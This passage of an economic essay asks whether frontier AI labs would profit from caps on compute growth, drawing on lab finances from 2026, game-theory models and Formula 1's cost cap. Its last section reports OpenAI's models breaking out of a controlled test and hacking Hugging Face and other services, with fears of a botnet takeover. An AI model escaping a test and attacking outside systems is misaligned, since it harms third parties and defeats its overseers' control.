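A strong lab may even gain from a cap that applies equally to every lab, if its advantage doesn't come from spending. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine changed the model so that the politician prefers one lobbyist's position, and found that a cap always helps that lobbyist. Similarly, a lab whose software is already on most office computers might welcome a cap that stopped rivals from overcoming that advantage with better AI.

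A growth cap based on each lab's own past use mostly avoids the problem. Che and Gale consider only a common cap, but one can extend their model to separate caps. If the strong lab can spend up to 48 and the weak one up to 24, the strong lab can win for certain by spending just over 24, so the weak lab stays out about three quarters of the time. Total spending falls to about 21, and the strong lab's average profit rises from 50 to 76. The weak lab earns nothing on average with or without this cap, so it has no reason to support it.

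### Where the money could go instead

A cap restrains only the compute that it counts. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Before the final run that trains a model for release, labs run experiments at various scales, generate data and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A cap that counts only the final run would therefore cover a minority of research compute, and labs could move money into the rest.

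A lab that isn't allowed to train a bigger model needs fewer experiments to prepare for one, but more experiments to get a better model out of a final run of the same size. It would probably move most of the money from the first kind of experiment to the second, so it would save little.

Labs use existing models to generate training data for new ones, including examples and worked solutions. This is inference, so a count of training operations can miss it. A regulator could add the operations used to generate the data to the new model's total, but AI Futures Project warns that a lab could have an outside company generate the data, or stockpile it before the rule starts. The lab would still pay for the compute, either directly or through the outside company's price.

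**Inference.** A lab can often get better answers from an existing model by running it longer on each problem. This moves the cost from training, which the lab pays for once, to every use of the model. Customers may cover this cost if they value the better answers, but the lab still needs the chips.

A lab can get around the cap with more efficient training algorithms, unless the rule adjusts for them. This could save money, because a lab can reuse a better algorithm at no extra cost once it has found one. But rivals would compete to find such algorithms, and would have reason to spend more on the search as long as it gave them an advantage.

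**Salaries.** Labs that could not compete with larger training runs might bid more for the best researchers, some of whom Meta offered enormous pay packages in 2025. Labs already spend heavily on things other than compute. Anthropic's research and development cost $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. That is at least $0.8 billion more than its whole compute bill, so at least that much went to other research expenses, including staff. Because few people have the necessary experience, much of the extra money would raise their pay without producing much more research. The labs would save nothing, and money that would have gone to chipmakers would go to employees instead.

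A lab can buy chips to serve customers and later use them for training, if the cap ends or the lab decides to break it. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different chips and clouds (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such software lowers costs and could also make it easier to change what chips are used for. Some chips are harder to reassign, such as those Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, because OpenAI doesn't control them. A lab that expects the cap to end has a reason to keep buying chips it can reassign, and if it does, it saves nothing.

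A lab can increase its training compute without buying more chips by running the ones it has for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the time labs spend training a frontier model has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, supplying roughly a third of the growth in training compute. If a cap prevented these longer runs, the chips would be free for other work, but the lab would already have paid for them.

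Many purchases are also hard to cancel. Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, much of it in contracts that last up to 20 years. A cap that began next year could prevent new orders but would not release Anthropic from these commitments. The company could recover the money only by finding another use for the compute or renting it to someone else.

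Labs might not want to cancel their compute orders anyway. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. As long as that shortage lasts, labs could sell customers the use of any chips the cap kept out of training, so their spending would hardly fall.

### Limiting the research share

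One response to the leaks is to count all research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post, proposes a fixed ceiling on each company's research compute, and a tax below the ceiling that rises with use. It would cap individual training runs separately only as a precaution against evasion. The tax could discourage chip purchases, but companies would pay some of the savings to the government.

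In August 2026, AI Futures Project suggested limiting the share of compute used for research. It published a fuller plan in November, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under this plan, companies would regularly publish reports on how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check them. The companies would then move compute from improving their models' capabilities to serving customers and to safety research.

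In the plan's example, the share of a company's compute used for capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share used for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Safety and other research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent, and so does the compute for detecting misuse. The plan also counts customer traffic that the company later trains on towards the capability share, which then falls from 66 to 20 per cent.

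The definition of capability research blocks several ways around the cap. In Dean and Larsen's version on the project's website, it includes experiments, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts in full. The cap doesn't cover salaries or ideas that researchers develop without much compute, and a company may buy as many chips as it likes.

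Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates sharply. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in the details, and they think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control. They plan to use the time to put a stronger policy in place.

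Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. Cutting the capability share from 66 to 15 per cent divides research compute by 4.4. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, its research compute returns to the old level after about 13 months and then keeps growing at the old rate. A share limit therefore sets research back once, whereas a growth cap that covered all research compute would slow it every year.

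The limit also gives a company a new reason to buy chips. To add one chip for research under a 15 per cent limit, it must add about 5.7 chips for other uses. Suppose a chip costs 1 a year and brings in r when it serves customers. The full cost of one more research chip is then

1 + 5.7 × (1 − r).

If customers pay 10 per cent less than their chips cost (r = 0.9), the research chip really costs 1.57. If they pay 10 per cent more, it costs 0.43, because profits from the customer chips cover the rest. The limit would therefore slow the spending race once the customer market was saturated. While customers still pay more than their chips cost, a company can expand its research and earn money by buying more of both kinds of chip.

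For now, customers seem to pay well above cost. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If less than a third of that compute served customers, as was true over the half-year, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than six dollars. Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, said in an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* that the compute Anthropic's own employees use could instead bring in billions of dollars in revenue.

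The next dollar would bring in less than the average, though, because a company has to cut its prices to sell much more at once. Demirer and colleagues estimate that price cuts barely raise revenue, so the drop could be large. But demand is also growing at any given price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites informal estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while supply grows three to four times. Raising the customer share from 19 to 51 per cent would multiply a company's capacity to serve customers by 2.7. With a year of normal supply growth as well, that capacity would reach 8 to 11 times its starting level, close to a year's growth in demand. On those figures, the companies could sell most of the compute they moved without large price cuts.

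A share limit could raise the labs' profits for a while by leading them to sell more to customers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain would instead come from spending less on chips.

### Formula 1's cost cap

Formula 1 motor racing, also an expensive technological competition, has had a binding cap on team spending since 2021. Before the cap, the richest teams reportedly spent more than $200 million a season and smaller ones could not compete, according to BlackBook Motorsport's *F1 team finances roundup*.

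Every Formula One team has the same spending cap. According to Formula One History's *F1 Cost Cap*, the organisers planned to set it at $175 million but lowered it to $145 million when the pandemic hurt the teams' finances. It then fell by $5 million a year to $135 million in 2023. Teams may spend $1.8 million more for each race above 21, and the total rises with inflation. The cap increased to $215 million in 2026, partly because it now includes costs that the earlier cap left out.

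Formula 1's cost cap, like a cap on training compute, covers only some spending. The *Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2024), issued by the sport's governing body, the FIA, limit "certain costs" and set a separate limit on capital expenditure. The 2021 cap excluded drivers' pay, marketing, administration and team travel, among other things. When the cap was new, City AM's *The Formula 1 cost cap* noted that it was unclear whether the cost of using sponsors' products would count. A dollar cap on AI would have the same difficulty, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic and also supply its compute, and could offer it a discount. A cap on the number of computing operations avoids this problem.

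Formula 1 teams have broken their cost cap rules, but apparently not by much. The FIA's *Cost Cap Administration* page lists settlements with Red Bull and Aston Martin for 2021, and with Alpine and Honda under separate rules for engine makers for 2023. Red Bull had exceeded the cap by less than 2 per cent, and it paid a $7 million fine and lost a tenth of its permitted aerodynamic testing for a year. For 2024 the FIA found that every team had stayed within the cap, although Aston Martin had made a procedural error in its paperwork.

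The Mercedes team's gross profit grew from £30 million in 2020 to £86 million in 2021, according to RacingNews365. Revenue rose from £355 million to £383 million and the cost of sales fell from £324 million to £297 million, each accounting for about half the improvement. The comparison isn't a clean test of the cap, because the pandemic had disrupted the 2020 season.

Costs fell by only 8 per cent, even though the cap was meant to cut spending on racing itself by about half. Much of a team's spending was exempt, and some of the money may have moved into exempt areas. Even so, the team made a record profit of £120 million in 2024, which City AM's *Formula 1 profits sustainable despite cap increase, says Mercedes team CFO* credits to both the cap and the sport's growing popularity. Without the cap, teams might well have spent the new income on faster cars. Nobody can say exactly how much of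 the profit is due to the cap, because there is no similar sport without one to compare.

Mercedes was also the kind of rival that loses from an equal cap in Che and Gale's model. It won the constructors' championship every year from 2014 to 2021 and none of the next three. New technical rules in 2022 may explain much of the decline. Yet the team earned its record profit after it stopped winning championships, so a strong competitor can lose its lead and still make more money when the market is growing and every rival's costs are limited.

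Formula 1 is an unusually favourable case for a spending cap. Spectators care mainly about which car is faster, and would hardly notice if every car were a second slower per lap, so limiting extra engineering takes little from the teams' joint income. Businesses that buy AI, however, care how well a model does their work, even if every rival's model is equally good, so a cap that slowed all the labs could reduce AI sales.

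## What the race costs, and what happens when returns or financing weaken

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent a record $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Its operations brought in about $42.3 billion of cash, $9.1 billion less than it spent. Alphabet had little trouble covering the gap. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a kind of bond. Its plan for the year would require another $63 billion to $73 billion of spending in the fourth quarter, at least a fifth more than in the third.

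Alphabet still made a profit because accountants spread a data centre's cost over the years it is in use, while the company pays the cash during construction. Other large cloud companies are probably in a similar position. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. April forecasts put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, counts $1.08 trillion of commitments by Alphabet, some of which run past 2031.

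OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in a year, from an annual rate of $13 billion to more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. But OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, so its compute alone probably costs more than it earns this year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its total compute commitments at $750 billion.

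Anthropic's finances are easier to see because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion, well over the company's revenue. Its net loss was $42 billion, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of financing that investors could later turn into shares.

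Anthropic's position improved quickly in 2026. The revenue figures in the table come from Williams (2026), *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The compute costs come from Fortune, Epoch AI and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
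|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | nearly 10 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's revenue rose by about three dollars for every extra dollar it spent on compute between the first quarter and the second, but by only about $1.20 between the second and the third. This comparison exaggerates the fall in returns. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term deals "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, so higher prices account for part of the increase in spending. Some of the extra compute also went into models that will earn money later. The figures can't be used to estimate b, the amount by which the whole market grows for each unit the labs spend, because one lab's revenue includes sales to customers taken from rivals.

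Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The third-quarter result includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### How much goes to training and research

A cap on training saves money only on the part of this spending that it restrains. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That left up to 73 per cent for research, training and smaller uses. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.1 billion for training models and about $2.7 billion for serving customers, which puts training at about 60 per cent of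 the two combined.

Final training runs take up only a minority of that research compute. Epoch AI reached this result mainly by estimating the number of operations in each final run, dividing by the number a rented chip actually performs in an hour, and multiplying by the hourly rent. Chips run far below their maximum speed, and Epoch AI assumes they reach 15 to 35 per cent of it in the main stage of training and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. The new evidence came from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had recently gone public. Larger American labs may divide their compute differently.

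As a rough illustration, suppose Anthropic spends $40 billion a year on compute and 70 per cent of that, $28 billion, goes to research. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate, research would cost $112 billion the next year. If a cap let research compute only double, research would cost about $38 billion, since each dollar also buys about 49 per cent more computation than a year before, and Anthropic would save $74 billion. If the cap counted only final runs, and these made up a third of research compute, Anthropic could save at most about $25 billion, and less if researchers used more compute on experiments instead.

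Both figures are probably too high. Another fourfold increase would take Anthropic's whole compute bill to $160 billion a year, more than all the cash and credit it had in September. The company would have to slow down at some point even without a cap, so some of the spending counted as savings would never have happened anyway.

A cap on frontier training and research would cover an even smaller share of the cloud companies' spending. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 60 to 73 per cent of the labs' compute went to research, as at Anthropic, their research used at most about 30 to 37 per cent of the world's AI compute. That share may have risen in 2026, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total, but it would be lower if Google and Meta devote more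 of their chips to customers than Anthropic does, as they may. Most of the $700 billion would probably still fall outside the cap.

### Who supplies the money

A company can pay for a data centre from its own cash flow, by borrowing, or by selling shares. AI labs have a fourth source, because the companies that sell them chips and computing power often help finance the purchase.

Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing for Anthropic from Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, along with $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent and carry 9 per cent interest. The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash as it falls due, so the debt would double in about eight years if Anthropic repaid nothing.

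Suppliers can also help without lending anything. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the other $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee, pays 8.5 per cent. The lenders on the cheaper debt are also repaid first, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates.

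Google supports the data centres in a similar way. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic. An intermediary called Fluidstack rents the buildings, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Anthropic announced this construction programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of debt before the company's sales rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

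These arrangements matter to the argument for a cap because they weaken an ordinary check on wasteful spending. A bank that doubted the race would be profitable could refuse to lend or charge a higher rate, but a lender with Broadcom's guarantee has much less reason to worry. Broadcom takes on that risk partly because it profits from selling the chips, so it may support a purchase that an investor with nothing to sell would consider unwise.

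### When the prize shrinks

In the three-lab example, each lab spends 200 competing for a prize of 900, and capping each lab's spending at 100 would double their profit. If AI turns out to be worth half as much to customers, the prize is only 450, and the result depends on whether the labs learn this before or after they commit their money.

| | Each lab spends | Profit without a cap | Profit with a cap at 100 |
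|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 900 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Prize of 450, known in advance | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Prize of 450, after each lab has committed 200 | 200 | −50 | −50, or 50 if the contracts end |
| Equal chance of 900 or 450, labs commit before they know | 150 | 75 on average | 125 on average |

If the labs learn in time that the prize has shrunk, each cuts its own spending to 100, and a cap at 100 changes nothing. They still face the dilemma, since a tighter cap at 50 would raise each lab's profit from 50 to 100. But halving their spending would now add only 50 to each lab's profit, compared with 100 when the prize was 900.

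When labs expect a smaller market, each chooses to spend less, so a cap has less waste to remove. Disappointing returns may therefore reduce demand for a cap, at least if "returns" means the size of the market, although some people expect them to increase it.

By contrast, the labs gain more from a cap the further b, the return on the next unit of spending, falls below 1. This return can fall while the market is still growing fast. For instance, better models might stop attracting new uses while businesses were still finding work for the existing ones. The labs would then have large revenues and a strong financial reason to want a cap.

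The last row of the table shows the results when labs must commit before they know the size of the prize. Each lab spends 150, then makes a profit of 150 if the market is large and breaks even if it is small. With the cap, its profit is 200 or 50. The cap therefore raises average profit by 50, compared with 100 if the prize were certain to be 900. But a lab with debts may care more about the bad case than the average. If it owes interest of 30 on top of its other costs, it can pay in a small market only with the cap.

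Once the labs have committed 200 each, a cap alone does no good, because each receives 150 and owes 200. To make a profit of 50, a lab needs a way out of half its contracts as well as a limit on its rivals.

### Whether labs could get out of their contracts

Anthropic's disclosed commitments have grown almost every time it has reported them. A draft prospectus in September listed $518 billion with six partners, and the amended filing in November listed $895.4 billion for all spending commitments, most of it for compute and infrastructure. The larger figure is about thirteen times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If it fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year.

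KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, gives the terms of the agreements in the September draft. Anthropic must spend $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay any shortfall whether or not it uses the capacity. Its $31.4 billion agreement with Microsoft is binding unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Neither side can cancel the $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with Broadcom unless the other defaults. These four commitments total $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the $518 billion.

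Most of the rest was with xAI, for up to $84.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic can cancel most of that with 90 days' notice. By October, its deals with Elon Musk's companies had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to Forlini. If a cap came into force, Anthropic would probably give up this compute first. The chips would then go back to xAI, a rival developer. A cap on every lab would stop xAI from using them for a larger training run, but it could still use them to serve its own customers.

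The exceptions in the Reuters report don't include a new law limiting training. Courts sometimes excuse a company from a contract that a new law makes illegal to perform, but renting chips would still be legal under a cap on training. Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers, so a court might well hold it to the contract. A government that wanted the cap to save developers money would probably have to deal with existing contracts in the same law.

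Ending a contract also shifts the loss to the supplier. In the example, freeing each of the three labs from 100 of its commitments would cost the suppliers 300 in payments. Any overall saving would depend on how much the suppliers had already built. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Closing a finished one would therefore save little. The suppliers would ask for compensation, and if the labs had to pay it in full, they would be no better off.

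A cap could still avoid some of the cost, because cancelling chips that nobody has made yet saves the resources needed to make them. Under Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip deal, lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Each delivery reduces the possible saving, so a cap that takes two years to negotiate would come too late for much of the current round of construction.

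Anthropic has made much firmer spending commitments than its customers have made to it. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, roughly 2 per cent of the compute and infrastructure commitments in the same prospectus. It has started to offer discounts to customers who accept minimum payments over several years. If many of them agree, a fall in demand would hurt it less. For now, its position resembles the third row of the table, where labs have fixed costs but variable income.

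### Three financial conditions

How much the labs would gain from a cap depends on the return they expect from further spending and on how easily they can raise money.

Labs have little financial reason to want a cap when returns are good and money is easy to raise, although a lab may still want its rivals capped.

The financial case for a cap is strongest when returns are doubtful but financing is still easy to get, which is the situation closest to the original dilemma. For this to happen, investors must keep funding spending that the labs themselves have begun to doubt. Supplier guarantees make that more plausible. The hope of a very large payoff for whichever lab gets furthest ahead could also keep investors interested, even when the likely return is poor.

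When money is scarce, labs spend less even if no rule requires it. If no lab in the example can raise more than 100, each spends 100 and keeps 200, as it would under an enforced cap.

The result is different if only some of the labs run short of money. Suppose two can raise no more than 100 each, while the third can spend as much as it likes. With a prize of 900, the rich lab does best by spending about 224, which nets it about 251 and each of the others about 112. A cap at 100 would net all three 200 each, so the poorer labs would each gain 88 and the rich one would lose 51. The poorer labs would therefore ask for the cap and the rich one would resist it, even leaving aside any chance it has of driving the others out.

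Financing may shrink soon after returns weaken. According to Rijo's account of the prospectus exhibits, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic's sales disappoint, it could lose some of its funding at the same time. Other investors may also withhold money, even without a contract clause that lets them. Labs might therefore have only months in which they doubt the returns but can still finance the race. A law or an international agreement usually takes years, so labs that wanted protection from a downturn would have to ask for it while business was still good.

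### How late 2026 fits

Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England saw borrowing for AI as a growing risk to the financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, or about two fifths of the capital spending that had been forecast for them in April. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was said to be stagnating.

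Alphabet's shareholders also seemed uneasy. In July the company raised its spending plans for the year and its shares fell more than 3 per cent in after-hours trading, although revenue and earnings had comfortably beaten forecasts. Eastmoney's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026) attributes this to doubts about how long the investment would take to pay off. Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) reports a larger after-hours fall in October, of 9.79 per cent, when Alphabet announced its third-quarter results and signalled still higher capital spending. The July fall is better evidence of discomfort with the spending itself, because the October results missed forecasts for revenue, adjusted earnings and free cash flow.

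Still, investors were willing to give Anthropic tens of billions of dollars, though they were plainly unsure what it was worth. Two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a planned price of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares. The company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week, and stood about 45 per cent above it on 4 December.

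Anthropic did not urgently need the money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its current rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still held $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

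The evidence on returns mostly points to a shortage of compute. Short-term compute costs much more than long-term compute, which would be unlikely if suppliers had idle capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, the company's tools for programmers and office workers, surprised Anthropic and led it to look for chips. In April, Kim (2026) described heavy AI users who hit limits after a few prompts and rearranged their workdays around the hours when they could get more.

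Google Cloud's results also suggest strong demand. Its revenue rose 103 per cent in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A cloud company that had built too much capacity would more likely be cutting its prices and earning less on each sale. In July, Google Cloud had more than $500 billion of orders for services it had yet to deliver.

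But some of Google Cloud's demand comes from labs competing for larger training runs, and it would disappear if they stopped. Anthropic alone has promised Google $111.1 billion, which would be about a fifth of those orders if they include its contract. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so some of that money may have come from Google itself. Anthropic's sales are better evidence of demand, because they come from businesses and individuals who use the models.

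There are also early signs of price competition. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That was only 3.5 per cent of the quarter's revenue, and the number of customers willing to pay still rose far faster than prices fell. More supply is also on the way. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The shortage could therefore end even if demand keeps growing.

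Late 2026 looks closest to the condition of good returns and easy money, though returns are more in doubt than they were in the spring. On financial grounds alone, the labs would probably have little interest in a cap. Their leaders called for a slowdown in September, but a need for financial relief seems a poor explanation, since Anthropic had just made its first operating profit when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued his call.

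The companies that came under some pressure in the autumn neither cut back nor presented a limit on compute as a way to save money. Alphabet sold shares and bonds to cover its shortfall and prepared to spend more. Anthropic signed longer contracts to replace expensive short-term compute. It agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for dedicated data centres, which it expects to be cheaper. The longer contracts lower the cost of each chip but leave Anthropic more exposed if demand falls. They would make much more sense for a company that expected to need the chips anyway than for one that hoped a cap would soon let it buy fewer.

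These firms were not desperate, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a lab in real trouble would do. Anthropic in late 2025 may be a better test. Its operating loss exceeded its revenue, yet it could still attract lenders. If doubtful returns and readily available financing make labs want a cap, Anthropic had good reason to ask for one, but it announced $50 billion of new infrastructure instead. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* recounts that Amodei did complain that December that some companies were taking too much risk. In February, he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals.

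Investors rewarded that caution at first. In April, Axios reported weaker demand for OpenAI's shares because of its heavy spending on compute. Then Anthropic's sales rose sharply, and it had too few chips to serve its customers. OpenAI began telling investors that its larger supply was an advantage, and by the third quarter Anthropic was paying extra for compute at short notice. An executive who saw this would probably worry more about buying too little compute than too much.

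## What developers say about racing, and how much it reveals

What AI developers say about the race depends on their audience. An executive selling shares wants heavy spending to sound wise, though US law punishes false statements to investors. An executive addressing legislators wants to sound responsible and faces less legal risk. A statement that lost the company money or customers is more likely to be sincere, because someone who didn't believe it would probably have kept quiet.

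A third test is whether the company acted on its words. A lab that offers to slow down if its rivals do hasn't broken its word by continuing to race while they do, but lobbying against a rule that would bind every lab is much more damaging to its credibility.

Developers might call for a slowdown because they fear what AI could do, because they want relief from expensive competition, or because limits would protect their lead. If the financial argument for a compute growth cap is right, there should be some sign that they want relief.

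### Statements to investors

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. If Alphabet built too many data centres, he said, it could use the extra ones elsewhere in its business for years, whereas failing to stay at the frontier would do real harm. Alphabet acted on this view, increasing its spending on capital equipment from about $13 billion in the quarter he was discussing to almost four times as much in the third quarter of 2026.

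Pichai was describing the best choice for one company, so his remark can't show whether the race makes the companies in it poorer as a group. His point about reusing data centres does suggest that Alphabet would gain less from a cap than a lab with no other use for its chips.

Developers told investors much the same thing in 2026, when Alphabet kept raising its spending plans and OpenAI presented its larger supply of compute as an advantage. Anthropic was preparing to sell its own shares and, as the media scholar Karpf (2026) put it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was "boasting about" a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. If revenue on that scale is available and better models are needed to reach it, a cap could make the labs poorer. But a company about to sell shares would probably describe its market generously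 anyway.

Investors would be a natural audience for a complaint about wasteful competition, because they would keep much of the savings from reducing it. Amodei came closest to making one when he complained that some of these companies were taking too much risk, but that is a claim about his own company's prudence and doesn't require a limit on anyone.

The companies also have a legal reason not to say publicly that they want relief from the spending race. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause for safety. An executive who publicly invited rivals to save money by spending less would be at greater legal risk, since that sounds like an invitation to form a cartel. A lab that wanted relief would therefore do better to talk about safety and not mention money.

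### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The employees wanted the means to slow down but did not propose a particular limit.

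That same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He wanted shared safety standards that a lab would have to meet before scaling further, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until those standards existed.

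Pachocki also described something close to a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". Yet he did not think that greatly accelerating the research was the right thing for researchers to do as a group, especially in the short term. He was worried about humans losing control of AI, and didn't mention wasted money.

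In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published six days later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents broke into systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

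Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the second step, he said, the democracies shouldn't slow down by more than their lead over China. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, and that coordinating their pace would give labs this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

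The heads of rival labs answered within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing. He was the only one of the three to make a promise, which was that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. None of them named a limit, so agreeing committed them to very little.

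At a staff meeting, Altman had already raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later in September, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

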